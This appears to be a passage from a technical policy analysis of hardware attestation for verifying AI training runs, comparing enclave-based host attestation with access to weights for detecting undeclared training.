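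Attesting the host could replace some of this recomputation. If an enclave on the CPU ran the optimizer and signed its inputs and outputs, and the accelerator signed the gradients, a declared run would have an unbroken hardware record. Memory would be an obstacle only for some models. In the 100-billion-parameter example, each host needs about 11 GB for its share of the gradients and optimizer state, which would fit in the 16 GB enclave that Jin and colleagues used. A sparse model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions would not fit, because it would need about 73 GB per host.

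It is unknown how much this arrangement would slow training. Jin and colleagues found that training a small image model entirely inside a CPU enclave took 31 times as long as normal training on a GPU, but most of that work was the forward and backward passes, which an offloaded run leaves on the accelerators. They did not test an enclave that ran only the optimizer.

A host CPU can also help a verifier in ways unrelated to the optimizer. Shavit suggests that an accelerator without its own attestation hardware could be permanently attached to a CPU that has it, which would then manage the snapshots.

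The main argument against attesting the host is that it adds little evidence of undeclared training. A host's signed report would not rule out an optimizer on another computer that the server can reach, but the new weights have to return to the accelerators wherever the optimizer runs. Cankaya goes further and recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

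A verifier looking for undeclared runs would therefore learn more from access to the weights, including any that the accelerators read from host memory, than from a signed report on the host's software. For declared runs, attesting the host could save some recomputation, but a verifier who can obtain the optimizer state and replay a sample of steps does not need host attestation. It is most valuable to a verifier who has neither option and must rely only on the accelerators' attestations and usage records.
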